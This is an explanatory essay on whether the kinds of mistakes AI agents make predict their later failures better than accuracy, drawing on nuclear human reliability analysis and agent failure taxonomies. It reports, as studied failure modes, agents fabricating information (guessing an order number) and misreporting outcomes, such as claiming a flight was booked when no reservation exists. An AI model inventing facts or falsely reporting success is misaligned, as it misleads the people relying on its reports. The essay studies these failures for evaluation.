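# Whether the kinds of mistakes an AI agent makes predict where it will fail next

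## The question, and what would count as an answer

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and reading the results. Developers and buyers mostly judge agents by how often they succeed on tasks whose outcomes can be checked. Researchers also read the records of failed attempts and sort the mistakes by kind, partly to repair the agents. These kinds of mistakes also seem likely to help with forecasting, because an agent that tends to skip steps should fail in different places from one that tends to make things up. The question is whether they forecast later failures better than the failure rate alone.

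Two hypothetical agents handle refund requests for an online shop. Each attempts 100 requests and fails at 20. The omitting agent leaves out a step in 15 of its 20 failures, either never checking the customer's identity or approving a refund and never issuing the payment. The guessing agent fills in missing information in 15 of its 20 failures. In each of those 15, the request has no order number, so the agent picks a likely-looking order and refunds that one.

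Both agents succeed on 80 percent of requests. The shop now wants to give one of them claims for damaged parcels, a job with three times as many steps but complete paperwork. The guessing agent looks like the better choice, since the new job has more to leave out and less to guess. Engineers who study human error have ways to quantify such a hunch, but the shop would need to know much more before relying on it. It would need to know whether another reader of the same records would have called those 15 failures omissions, and whether the omitting agent would omit as much on a different hundred requests or these ones contained a step that any agent might miss. It would also need to know how the claims software handles omissions. If the software refuses to close a claim with an empty field, a dropped step would only delay the claim by a few seconds. The 80 percent figure also doesn't show whether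 the failures would fall on the same requests next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes accuracy in general on this point, because an agent that keeps failing at the same tasks can have the same score as one that fails at random.

Real agents differ in this way. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a test of agents whose tools break down, reports that models with similar final scores failed in different ways. A Qwen model and GPT-4o often kept retrying without adapting, while Kimi-K2.6 more often used its tools too little. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) found that coding agents with nearly equal success rates also search, edit and test in measurably different ways. It is much less clear that these differences predict where an agent will fail next.

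### Terms

A model needs a scaffold to act. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and runs its actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. An agent's habit of skipping steps could therefore come from either the model or the scaffold.

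A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's actions and messages and the responses it received. Because a model's output varies, the same agent can succeed in one run of a task and fail in the next, so an agent has a success rate on each task. Accuracy is the share of tasks or runs that an agent gets right.

An error profile is the share of an agent's errors that falls under each kind. *CODA-BENCH* (2026), a test of programming agents on data-heavy work, built simple profiles by sorting a sample of 200 failures by hand. Of GPT-5.5's failures, 44.0% came from faulty analysis code and 33.0% from not finding the right data. For Kimi-K2.6, a weaker agent on the same scaffold, the order was reversed, with 40.7% from not finding the data and 34.7% from faulty code. The shares always add up to 100%, so an agent with two errors and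 an agent with two hundred can have identical profiles. Profile and accuracy are therefore separate measures, though they may be correlated in practice, as they seem to be here.

Engineers have long distinguished errors from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. It adds that many errors never cause a failure. For agents, an error is a wrong step and a failure is a wrong outcome. An agent that queries the wrong table, sees an empty result and then queries the right table has made an error and recovered from it. The outcome is what actually happened, which may differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may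 announce at the end that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation.

Agents recover from mistakes often enough to matter. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 36.9% of the successful trajectories it examines. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake.

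Two agents can have the same failure rate even if one makes more mistakes and recovers from more of them. If one agent errs in 50 of 100 runs and recovers in 30 of those, while another errs in 25 and recovers in 5, both fail 20 times. In a setting where nothing signals a mistake, so that neither ever recovers, they would fail 50 and 25 times. Anyone who builds a profile of an agent's mistakes therefore has to decide whether to classify the errors in all runs or only those that made a run fail, and the two profiles may differ.

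### Four forecasts

"Where the agent will fail next" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

One kind of forecast is about which tasks on a list the agent will get wrong. A manager needs it to decide which tasks to give the agent and which to give a stronger model or a person. The answer depends largely on task difficulty, meaning how often runs of a given task fail, and a forecaster can often estimate that without watching the agent.

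A forecast about a run in progress serves another decision: whether to stop an agent that is, for instance, forty steps into a job. Knowing that the task is hard helps little, because a score based on difficulty is the same for every run of that task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that predictors can look strong across a whole benchmark (a standard set of tasks) while doing no better than chance among runs of the same task.

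The same agent may also face changed conditions, such as longer tasks, patchier records, different tools or reworded instructions. This is the shop's problem, and it is where error profiles have the best chance of helping, since the old accuracy figure contains no information about which part of the work has changed. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by the original accuracy, with the result capped at 1. If two agents start at 80 percent and drop to 60 and 76, their ratios are 0.75 and 0.95. An error profile would be useful if it could be used to predict which agent would drop further.

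Finally, when developers replace a model, people who built checks around the old model's usual mistakes want to know whether the new one will fail in the same ways. *ProbeAgent* (2026) found that among pairs of agents that differed only in model version or in scaffold, 4 of 9 (44%) shared at least one group of similar failures, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs (14%). This suggests that some failures carry over. But nine pairs are very few, and some of them shared a model and differed only in scaffold, so those pairs don't show what happens when a model is replaced.

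### Four conditions

An error profile can improve any of these forecasts only if four things are true. Each could be false, and we can say in advance what evidence would count against it.

People have to be able to sort errors reliably, so two readers who independently review the same trajectory should assign the error to the same kind much more often than chance. If they don't, the profile describes the reader rather than the agent. Rahman and colleagues had two AI judges sort mistakes into ten broad families and, within these, 88 fine categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges reached 0.66 on the families and only 0.30 on the fine categories. Sorting may therefore be reliable for broad families but not for the fine categories, which would allow the most specific forecasts. Agreement is also not enough on its own, because two judges can share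 a bias and agree on the wrong label.

The profile has to persist. An agent that mostly omits steps on one set of tasks should mostly omit steps on another, and its two profiles should resemble each other more than they resemble other agents' profiles. If an agent's profile differed as much between two sets of tasks as profiles differ between agents, that would be evidence against persistence, because the tasks would explain the omissions. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that the share of each model's failures under each kind varied by less than 2 to 3 percentage points across three scaffolds. This is favorable evidence for persistence across scaffolds, but the test scenarios stayed the same, and a buyer with new work cares more about whether the profile persists when the scenarios change.

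An agent's error profile can help predict its failures on a new job only if the new conditions affect some kinds of error more than others. For example, longer tasks should multiply omissions more than guesses, and missing information should do the opposite. If every kind of error instead became 50% more common whenever the work got harder, both of the shop's agents would go from 20 failures to 30, whatever kinds of error made up the 20. The profile would then not help predict failures on the new job, even if it was stable and every error in it was sorted correctly.

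The last condition is incremental validity, a term from psychological testing for how much a measure improves a forecast that already uses the available measures. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit the idea to the psychologist Lee Sechrest. He argued in 1963 that a test meant for practical use should not only beat chance but also improve on what an assessor can predict from easily and routinely collected data, such as a brief interview. Researchers usually start with a forecast based on the existing measure, then add the new one and see how much the forecast improves. This credits any predictive information the two measures share to the existing one. For agents, the forecast should include accuracy before the error profile is added. If the forecast is about particular tasks, it should also include task difficulty before the profile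 is added. The condition fails if the profile doesn't improve predictions on tasks that weren't used to build the forecast, however accurately the profile describes past errors.

Psychologists have run a very similar test. Hunsley and Meyer describe a study that tried to predict schoolchildren's reading and mathematics achievement from the separate parts of an intelligence test. The researchers entered each child's mean score first, then the spread of the scores, then the shape of the profile. The spread did not significantly improve the prediction but the shape did, though with large samples a statistically significant gain can still be too small to justify the extra work.

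A profile can also predict failures better than accuracy does while capturing nothing specific to the agent. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, forecast how much accuracy language models would keep on various tasks after compression, which shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run. Forecasts from a model's own profile of fragile tasks missed by about 0.11 to 0.12, and forecasts from its accuracy before compression missed by about 0.19 to 0.21. But profiles borrowed from other families of models did almost as well as the model's own. The study tested models giving short answers rather than agents, and its profiles recorded weak tasks rather than kinds of error, so the numbers do not carry over to agents. A study of agents can still use the same control, which is to compare forecasts from an agent's own profile with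 forecasts from the average profile of other agents. If both predict the guessing agent's future equally well, there is no need to read that agent's trajectories.

### Why accuracy is hard to beat

Accuracy is well defined and easy to measure. Once someone has written a check for the right outcome, a computer can apply it to any number of runs. A failure profile takes more work because someone has to read the runs and classify the failures. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) went through 900 trajectories by hand to find the recurring failure patterns of just three models. AI judges reduce this work but introduce the disagreements described above.

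A profile is also less precise than an accuracy figure because it uses only the failed runs rather than all of them. With 100 runs and 80 successes, the standard error of the accuracy figure (the typical size of its sampling error) is 4 percentage points. The omitting agent's 75% share of omissions is based on 20 failures, and its standard error is about 10 points. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because an agent with 95% accuracy fails only five times in 100 runs. Checking the successful runs for errors that the agent corrected would provide more data, but it would require a lot of reading.

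A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores across twelve benchmarks. Several factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark modestly better than a single index did when the methods were linear, but the advantage reversed with methods based on decision trees. To be useful, a profile of an agent's mistakes has to predict some of what overall accuracy doesn't, so it has to be more than a sign of how strong the agent is. If weak agents mostly fail to find the data and strong agents mostly write faulty analysis code, then anyone who knows an agent's accuracy can already guess its profile.

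Roig writes that an accuracy of 75% gives no information about how the other 25% of cases fail. That is true, but it is usually enough to predict that about 25 of the next hundred similar runs will fail. To test the value of an agent's error profile most fairly, a researcher would therefore take agents with equal accuracy and different profiles, record in advance which agents should be hurt more by which change in the work, and then make the change.

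## How human reliability analysis sorts errors and calculates with them

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people will make mistakes in work where mistakes are dangerous. Much of it developed around nuclear power, where the risk of a serious accident depends on how often pumps and valves fail and on whether operators do the right things in time. Analysts estimate the probability of operator error. Their best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

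*A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* quotes Swain's broad definition of a human error as an action, or a failure to act, that "exceeds some limit of acceptability". The definition doesn't depend on what the person was thinking. Someone has to choose the limit, and a stricter limit means more of the same behavior counts as error.

### Sorting by appearance and by cause

THERP mainly divides errors into omissions, where someone skips a step, and commissions, where someone does a step incorrectly. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) work through an emergency procedure in which an operator has to adjust four valves that control the injection of water into the reactor. An operator who skips this step makes an omission, while one who adjusts three of the valves and then turns a similar-looking switch beside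 them makes an error of commission. Commissions also include misreading a display, turning the right switch the wrong way and doing things out of order.

The psychologist James Reason instead sorted errors by where things went wrong between the intention and the act. His four kinds also underlie the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, a survey of motorists, and researchers have begun to apply them to incidents involving AI.

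| Kind | What goes wrong | Everyday example | Control-room example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | The plan is right but the action comes out wrong | Pouring orange juice on cereal | Turning the switch next to the intended one |
| Lapse | The plan is right but part of it drops out of memory | Leaving home without the letter one meant to post | Taking a phone call and resuming the procedure one line too far down |
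| Mistake | The action goes as planned but the plan is wrong | Taking a slower road in the belief that it is faster | Treating a leak as a different fault with similar symptoms |
| Violation | The person knows the rule and departs from it on purpose | Driving well over the speed limit | Signing off a valve check without going to look at the valve |

People can violate a procedure without malice. Bell and Swain exclude sabotage from their analysis and assume that employees who depart from a procedure believe that their own way is safer, cheaper or more efficient, or that the written step is unnecessary.

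Specialists don't always agree on how to classify these kinds of error. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, group lapses with mistakes as errors that arise in planning. Reason placed lapses between planning and action, when a person has to keep an intention in memory. His placement is more useful for prevention, because better planning does little to help someone who forgets a good plan.

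Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, sorted behavior by how much thinking it takes. Skill-based performance is practiced and nearly automatic, like changing gear in a car or nudging a heater switch to hold a pressure steady. In rule-based performance, a person recognizes a situation and applies a known rule, such as stopping at a red light or starting emergency cooling when a water level falls below 12%. In knowledge-based performance, no rule fits and people have to work out what to do from what they know, as when a driver in a strange town finds the road closed or a crew has two instruments that contradict each other. Reason linked the two schemes by treating slips and lapses as skill-based errors and dividing mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. Bell and Swain note that most of the probabilities in the THERP handbook are for rule-based actions, with relatively little on errors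 of interpretation or decision.

Erik Hollnagel, another researcher on human error, used the biological terms phenotype for how an error looks and genotype for what produced it. If an operator leaves a valve closed, that omission is the phenotype, and the genotype might be a distraction or a wrong label. Omission and commission describe appearances, whereas lapse, mistake and violation describe causes. A forecast needs both, because an error's appearance largely determines which checks will catch it, and its cause determines which changes in the work will make it more common.

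### One missed step, three causes

The difference matters most for missed steps. Bell and Swain's emergency procedure requires an operator to go to a stairwell two levels below the control room and make sure a certain valve is closed. If the operator never goes, the log shows a missing check, which is an omission under any definition.

A skipped valve check could be a lapse, if the operator meant to go but forgot after a phone call. It could be a mistake, if the operator wrongly believed that a colleague had already closed the valve and that the step no longer applied. Or it could be a violation, if the operator knew that nobody had checked but decided not to walk over because the valve is always closed.

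These three operators would respond differently to almost any change. A box to tick beside the step would help the forgetful operator, but the mistaken operator would tick it in good faith, and the rule-breaking one might tick it without doing the step. More phone calls should produce more lapses, and a hotter stairwell should produce more violations. An analyst who knows only that the error was an "omission" can therefore predict the effect of some remedies, such as sending a second person to look at the valve, but can tell little about what will make the omission more frequent. An interview might settle the cause, but people forget steps that they never thought important, and then even the operator may not know which kind of error it was.

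THERP mostly works from how an error appears. In their example, Bell and Swain give the missing check an omission probability of 0.01 without separating its possible causes. They do warn analysts against assuming that staff will always follow plant policies.

### A THERP calculation

The stairwell valve comes from a short calculation that shows the whole method. About an hour after a small leak opens in the reactor's cooling system, a senior operator in the control room has to send a junior operator to do three jobs on different levels of the plant. The analysts estimate the probability that the operators omit at least one of the four steps (giving the order and doing the three jobs).

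They start with a basic error probability for each step from the handbook's tables, here 0.01 for all four. Then they adjust for working conditions, which analysts call performance-shaping factors. Stress in an emergency doubles every probability. The junior operator also has to wear hot, uncomfortable protective clothing, which doubles the probabilities for the three jobs again. Next they account for the chance of recovery. If the senior operator forgets to give the order, a colleague may remind him, which roughly halves that probability, but nobody is there to remind the junior operator.

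| Step left out | Basic | With stress | With protective clothing | With reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering the three jobs | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Checking the stairwell valve | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Setting the pump-room valves | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sealing off the pump rooms | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The reminder only halves the first probability because colleagues in one control room rely on each other. If they worked independently, the chance that both forget would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. For people who depend heavily on each other, THERP sets the chance that the second also misses the error at (1 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.51, so the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.51, or about 0.01.

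The analysts combine the steps by multiplying their chances of success, which gives 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.876. The chance that something gets left out is about 12.4%. The basic probabilities alone would have given 3.9%, so most of the estimate comes from the adjustments.

All four errors here are omissions. The control-room half of the same exercise contains several kinds of error and shows why the kind matters to the forecast. In THERP, analysts look up the probability of an omission by how the worker receives instructions, for example in a long written list without boxes to tick. They look up the probability of a commission by the equipment, such as the type of display or the spacing of the switches. Stress doubles the error probability for single, well-defined actions and multiplies it by five for tasks that require continuous monitoring.

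Bell and Swain first estimate the chance of failure in the control room at 8.2%. The estimate drops to 7.3% when they include an alarm that would remind an operator who forgot to watch a water tank. Replacing two hard-to-read displays with clearer ones lowers it to 4.2%, entirely because operators make fewer reading errors. An analyst could have predicted that improvement only by knowing how much of the 7.3% came from misreading those two displays.

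An error profile is supposed to allow this kind of forecast, but in THERP the forecast follows from multipliers that the analysts supply. Bell and Swain acknowledge that the data are weak. Most of the probabilities are extrapolations from similar tasks in other industries, and the ranges around them are based on judgment.

The method also handles omitted actions better than actions the procedure didn't call for. Bell and Swain consider the latter only occasionally. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) reports that most current plant risk assessments model a failure to respond as the procedure requires as an omission. The method therefore offers the least help with errors such as an AI agent making up an order number, an action its instructions don't mention.

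### The same arithmetic for two agents

THERP assigns the 0.01 to the step and applies it to any qualified operator with at least six months in the job. Forecasting from an error profile uses the same arithmetic, but with numbers specific to a particular agent.

Two more invented agents, A and B, each fail in 20 of 100 runs. Both fail 3 times through misread instructions. A's other failures come from 14 omissions and 3 guesses, while B's come from 3 omissions and 14 guesses. Then either the owner adds a checker, a program that spots skipped steps and gets 80% of them repaired, or the records become less complete and failures from guessing triple.

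| Failures per 100 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original conditions | 14 + 3 + 3 = 20 | 3 + 14 + 3 = 20 |
| With the checker | 2.8 + 3 + 3 = 8.8 | 0.6 + 14 + 3 = 17.6 |
| With patchier records | 14 + 9 + 3 = 26 | 3 + 42 + 3 = 48 |

With the checker, B fails twice as often as A, although their accuracy was identical. The general rule is to multiply the number of failures of each kind by that kind's factor and add the results. A has 11 more omissions than B and 11 fewer guesses, so A's failures minus B's equal 11 × (omission factor − guessing factor). The difference is 11 × (0.2 − 1) = −8.8 with the checker and 11 × (1 − 3) = −22 with the patchy records. If the two factors are equal, the difference is zero, however large they are.

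The profiles account for only part of the forecasts' accuracy here. A forecaster who knew about the checker and the patchy records, but had only the average profile of the two agents, would predict a failure rate of 13.2% for each agent with the checker and 37% with patchy records. Those forecasts would miss by 4.4 and 11 percentage points, which is the most that knowing each agent's own profile could improve them in this example.

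The calculation also assumes that each failed run has one decisive error. If half of A's 14 omission runs also contain a bad guess that would have made them fail anyway, the checker can save only 80% of the other seven, and A fails 14.4% of the time instead of 8.8%.

The forecast also depends on correct labels. If a reader mislabeled 5 guesses as omissions, so that only 9 of the 14 were real, the checker would repair 7.2 failures instead of 11.2, and A would end at 12.8%. Even with perfect labels, the omission count in a sample of 20 failures has a sampling error of about two, so A's usual number could easily be 12 or 16. That alone moves the forecast with the checker to 10.4% or 7.2%, before counting any uncertainty in the total of 20 failures. And if A's omissions came from one awkward form that the new work doesn't use, the profile won't apply to that work at all.

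The factors may also be wrong. The calculation assumes that the checker repairs 80% of each agent's omissions and changes nothing else. But a checker that sends back a form with an empty field may lead an agent to invent an entry. If that happens in a quarter of A's repairs, 2.8 omissions turn into guesses and A's failure rate rises to 11.6%. Tripling is also impossible for an agent that already fails through guessing in 40 of 100 runs, because that would mean 120 failed runs out of 100.

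None of these corrections makes A worse than B with the checker, but together they could shrink the gap a good deal. The 80% and the threefold increase were also invented. A real forecaster would have to measure such factors or guess them, and nuclear engineers have tested how well experts guess.

### Fourteen crews in a simulator

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the main test of HRA methods. In a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway, fourteen crews of licensed operators responded to emergencies they had not seen in advance. Thirteen teams of analysts, nearly all using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at specific tasks and why. Assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results, then compared the two.

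In this type of plant, hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes inside steam generators and boils a separate supply of water. The analysts made predictions for two kinds of emergency. In the first, a tube ruptures and radioactive water leaks into the steam side. The crew has to find the damaged generator, isolate it, cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the second, the generators lose their water supply. The crew then has to start "bleed and feed", which means pumping water straight into the reactor and letting it out through relief valves. The predictions covered nine possible failures in the first emergency and four in the second.

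Each emergency came in a simple version and a complicated one. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) lists how many crews failed. Simulator problems left usable data from only ten crews for the loss-of-feedwater emergency.

| Task | Crews that failed, simple version | Crews that failed, complicated version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and isolate the ruptured generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
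| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

(The NRC's own summary has every crew succeeding at the simple version of the first task.)

The complicated tube rupture began with a broken steam line, and the radiation alarms stayed silent, so the usual signs of a rupture were missing. The number of crews that failed to identify the rupture rose from one to seven, while failures in the response steps of cooling and lowering the pressure hardly changed. An error profile can forecast failures only if a change in conditions affects some kinds of error more than others. This evidence is limited because it sorts failures by task rather than by kind of error, and because the experimenters designed the scenario to hide the rupture.

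The contrast was even sharper when a relief valve stuck partly open and crews had five minutes to close a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve open closed the second valve in time, while all seven whose indicator wrongly showed it closed failed to. These failures would be logged as omissions, but they had little to do with forgetfulness, and a tick-box would not have prevented them.

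The analysts' probabilities were poor for these cases. Liao, Bone and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, describe a team that used ASEP, a simplified relative of THERP, and gave the misleading-indicator failure a probability of 0.025. At that probability, the chance of all seven crews failing independently would be about six in a trillion. The team had assumed that crews following a procedure no longer needed to diagnose anything, so it counted only errors in carrying out the steps. In the loss-of-feedwater scenarios, where the analysis did include diagnosis, one estimate appears too high. It gave a probability of 0.312 to a failure that none of seven crews made. The evidence for this error is weaker, because at that probability all seven crews would still succeed about 7% of the time.

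Across all the methods, predictions for the hardest tasks were often too low, but no method was consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that, even after the highest and lowest estimates were dropped, the rest differed by a factor of 30 to 100 for the tube ruptures and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. Nobody can tell which predictions were right for the easy tasks because, as Bye (2018) explains in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, fourteen successes out of fourteen are consistent with a failure probability of either one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

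The predicted rankings were better, at least when the methods were pooled. The pooled predictions put the four hardest tube-rupture failures in the right order but didn't clearly separate the five easier ones. Individual methods disagreed about the order, and some gave similar probabilities to tasks that most crews failed and tasks that no crew failed.

Teams that had studied the scenario more closely were better at foreseeing the causes of failure. The difficulties that the ASEP teams predicted in the tube ruptures rarely matched the ones the crews had, except for the two easiest failures. According to the NRC, teams that asked how a crew could go wrong, and in what circumstances, often described what later happened in the simulator. Yet their probabilities weren't reliably better, because they had no dependable way to turn a good description into a probability. This is discouraging for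 anyone who hopes to get a failure rate from reading an agent's trajectories, but more encouraging for a modest use, such as judging which of two changes will hurt more.

All seven crews that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed met the second, although most teams had assumed that missing the first would make a crew more likely to miss the next. The crews kept getting new information as the generators dried out, and the standard THERP-based treatment of dependence made little allowance for that. Recovery also seemed to depend on the kind of error. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes slips and lapses as easier to detect and correct soon, while difficulties in understanding the situation seemed to have more serious consequences.

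In a follow-up study with four crews at an American plant's training simulator, more than one team applied the same method, to show how much of the disagreement came from the analysts. Estimates for most tasks still differed by a factor of 10 to 30. For an uncomplicated tube rupture, they differed by a factor of about 1,000, although all the teams agreed that it was the easiest task. Some totals also looked reasonable for the wrong reason. One ASEP team's estimate for a hard bleed-and-feed task came mainly from errors in carrying out the response, when the real challenge was to notice that a pump's apparently normal flow wasn't reaching the generators. A plant that relied on this estimate might have improved its switches instead of helping operators notice the problem.

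All these predictions were about a typical crew, so they can't show whether a particular crew's habits predict its later failures. An experiment by Braarud and Johansson at Halden, which Bye summarizes, comes closer. Observers rated how well each crew thought together, including whether it looked beyond the written procedure. Crews with higher ratings diagnosed the problem faster in complicated scenarios, but the rating had no relation to diagnosis time in simple ones. The observers rated teamwork rather than errors, but an agent's error profile would similarly have to help explain its performance in hard conditions to be useful.

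The Halden researchers found it harder than they expected to identify the causes of failures afterwards. From video recordings, simulator logs and interviews with the crews, they could usually see where a crew ran into trouble, but Bye writes that they struggled to trace a failure to one factor. A faulty sensor might have hidden a symptom, but a better procedure would have led the crew to look elsewhere, and better training would have let the crew cope with the existing procedure.

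## How errors are identified in an agent's trajectory

People who read an agent's trajectory have much the same difficulty as the Halden researchers, even though an agent leaves a fuller record than a control-room crew and they can reread it. They can usually see that a run went wrong, but they disagree about the cause. An error profile counts the causes they assign, so it depends on exactly what they were looking for.

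### One run, three labels

Suppose the online shop's agent produces this run.

1. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived cracked last week and gives an email address but no order number.
2. The agent mistypes the address, finds no such customer, corrects the typo and searches again.
3. The order database returns ten orders, one of them for a kettle, with a note at the end that four more orders are on a second page.
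4. The agent refunds the kettle on the list, which the shop delivered fourteen months ago.
5. The agent looks up the refund, sees that it went through and tells the customer that the money for the cracked kettle is on its way.

A reader who labels the symptom, the point where the failure shows, will pick step 5. There the agent checked that a refund existed but not that it was for the right kettle, so the reader labels the error "incorrect verification".

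A reader looking for the first error the agent never recovered from will skip the typo and pick step 4, where the agent treated a partial list as complete. The reader could classify this error as a misread tool result or, if they focus on the second page the agent never opened, as an omission.

A reader who wants the cause has to ask why the agent ignored the note, and the trajectory doesn't settle that. Suppose the shop's engineers discover that the scaffold cuts the last line off long tool results before passing them to the model. The model never saw the note, and the cause is a fault in the scaffold. (The model did see the delivery date, so it isn't entirely innocent.)

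These labels lead to different forecasts. If the agent is bad at verification, it should also miss wrong outcomes that have other causes. If it misreads tool results, it should struggle wherever tools return long or messy output. If the scaffold is at fault, the shop should expect trouble with customers who have more than ten orders, even after replacing the model.

### How four schemes are built

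The best-known scheme for classifying symptoms is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced it for systems in which several agents divide up a job. Six experts studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks and grouped what went wrong into 14 modes, several of which can occur in one run. Five are problems with the system's design, such as disobeying the task specification, repeating steps or not knowing when to stop. Six are misalignments between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or acting against one's own stated reasoning. The last three are stopping too early, verifying too little and verifying incorrectly.

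*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs on IT-Bench, where agents diagnose faults in computer systems. The three models' error profiles look distinct. For example, GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history in 24% of runs, Kimi-K2 in 7% and Gemini-3-Flash in none. But some of the difference tracks the models' overall ability. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average score, 75.5%, and averaged 2.6 failure modes per failed run. Kimi-K2 scored 28.6% and averaged 4.7, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.4% and averaged 5.3.

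Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists how often it appeared:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The label and the outcome come from the same finished run, so the link between them doesn't show that the label can forecast failure. To test that, a researcher would have to use labels from earlier runs to predict failures in later ones. The link is also partly a matter of definition, since an agent that checks its work and wrongly declares success has verified incorrectly. Its strength varies by model, too. The label is nearly five times as common in Gemini-3-Flash's failures as in its successes, but less than twice as common for the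 other two models. That may be why Sebin and colleagues also list it among the errors that agents can recover from.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, label the critical failure step, defined as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. Their annotators read 170 failed runs, marked the failures in each, and gave the critical failure one of nine categories. Five categories describe what the agent did: it departed from its instructions or plan, invented information, called a tool incorrectly, misinterpreted a tool's output or misunderstood the user's goal. Four describe its circumstances: the user gave too little information, no tool existed for the request, a safety policy or access restriction blocked the run, or a system went down. The choice of step matters a lot in long runs, because only one failure per run counts toward the error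 profile. The 44 runs on web and file tasks contained 295 failures, nearly seven each.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models both to read failures and to sort them into categories. In the ErrorMap method, a model reviews each wrong answer by first listing what a correct answer would need, using the reference answer and other models' correct answers where they exist. It then finds the first major error and describes it in a few words of its own. Another round of prompts groups these descriptions into categories and refines them batch by batch. ErrorAtlas is the set of 17 categories produced by running ErrorMap on about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The categories range from "logical reasoning error", the most common, to "error detection failure". Most of the failures are single answers rather than agent runs, so the study offers less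 evidence about how agents recover from errors.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) look for the causes of incidents. They adapt aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which traces accidents from an organization's practices down to the unsafe act, and divide causes into three kinds of factor. System factors, such as the agent's training data, standing instructions and scaffold, are in place before it starts work. Contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a web page containing malicious text, are specific to the task. Cognitive errors are breakdowns in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and they are closest to the harm. In the kettle run, the agent's mistake at step 4 would be a cognitive error that a system factor contributed to.

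The framework produces hypotheses about a cause. To test them, Ezell and colleagues write, an investigator would need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Someone with only the trajectory will often lack the information needed to test them. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, could code causes separately from symptoms because they studied 385 software faults that developers had reported and, in many cases, repaired. A repair is good evidence of what was broken, but a failed run usually comes without one. In their study, mismatched data formats caused 28.0% of the faults, and changes in other software that the agents relied on caused 21.9%.

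None of these schemes was designed to predict which agents will do worse on longer tasks or with less information. A scheme for that purpose would ideally count omissions, misread instructions and unsupported guesses, but the published labels match these kinds of error only loosely.

| Kind of error | Nearest labels in MAST | Nearest labels in AgentRx | Nearest labels in ErrorAtlas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
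| Omission | No or incomplete verification; premature termination | Parts of "instruction/plan adherence failure" and "invention of new information" | Missing required element |
| Misread instruction | Parts of "disobey task specification" and "task derailment" | Intent–plan misalignment | Specification misinterpretation |
| Unsupported guess | Fail to ask for clarification | Invention of new information | Part of "factual error" |

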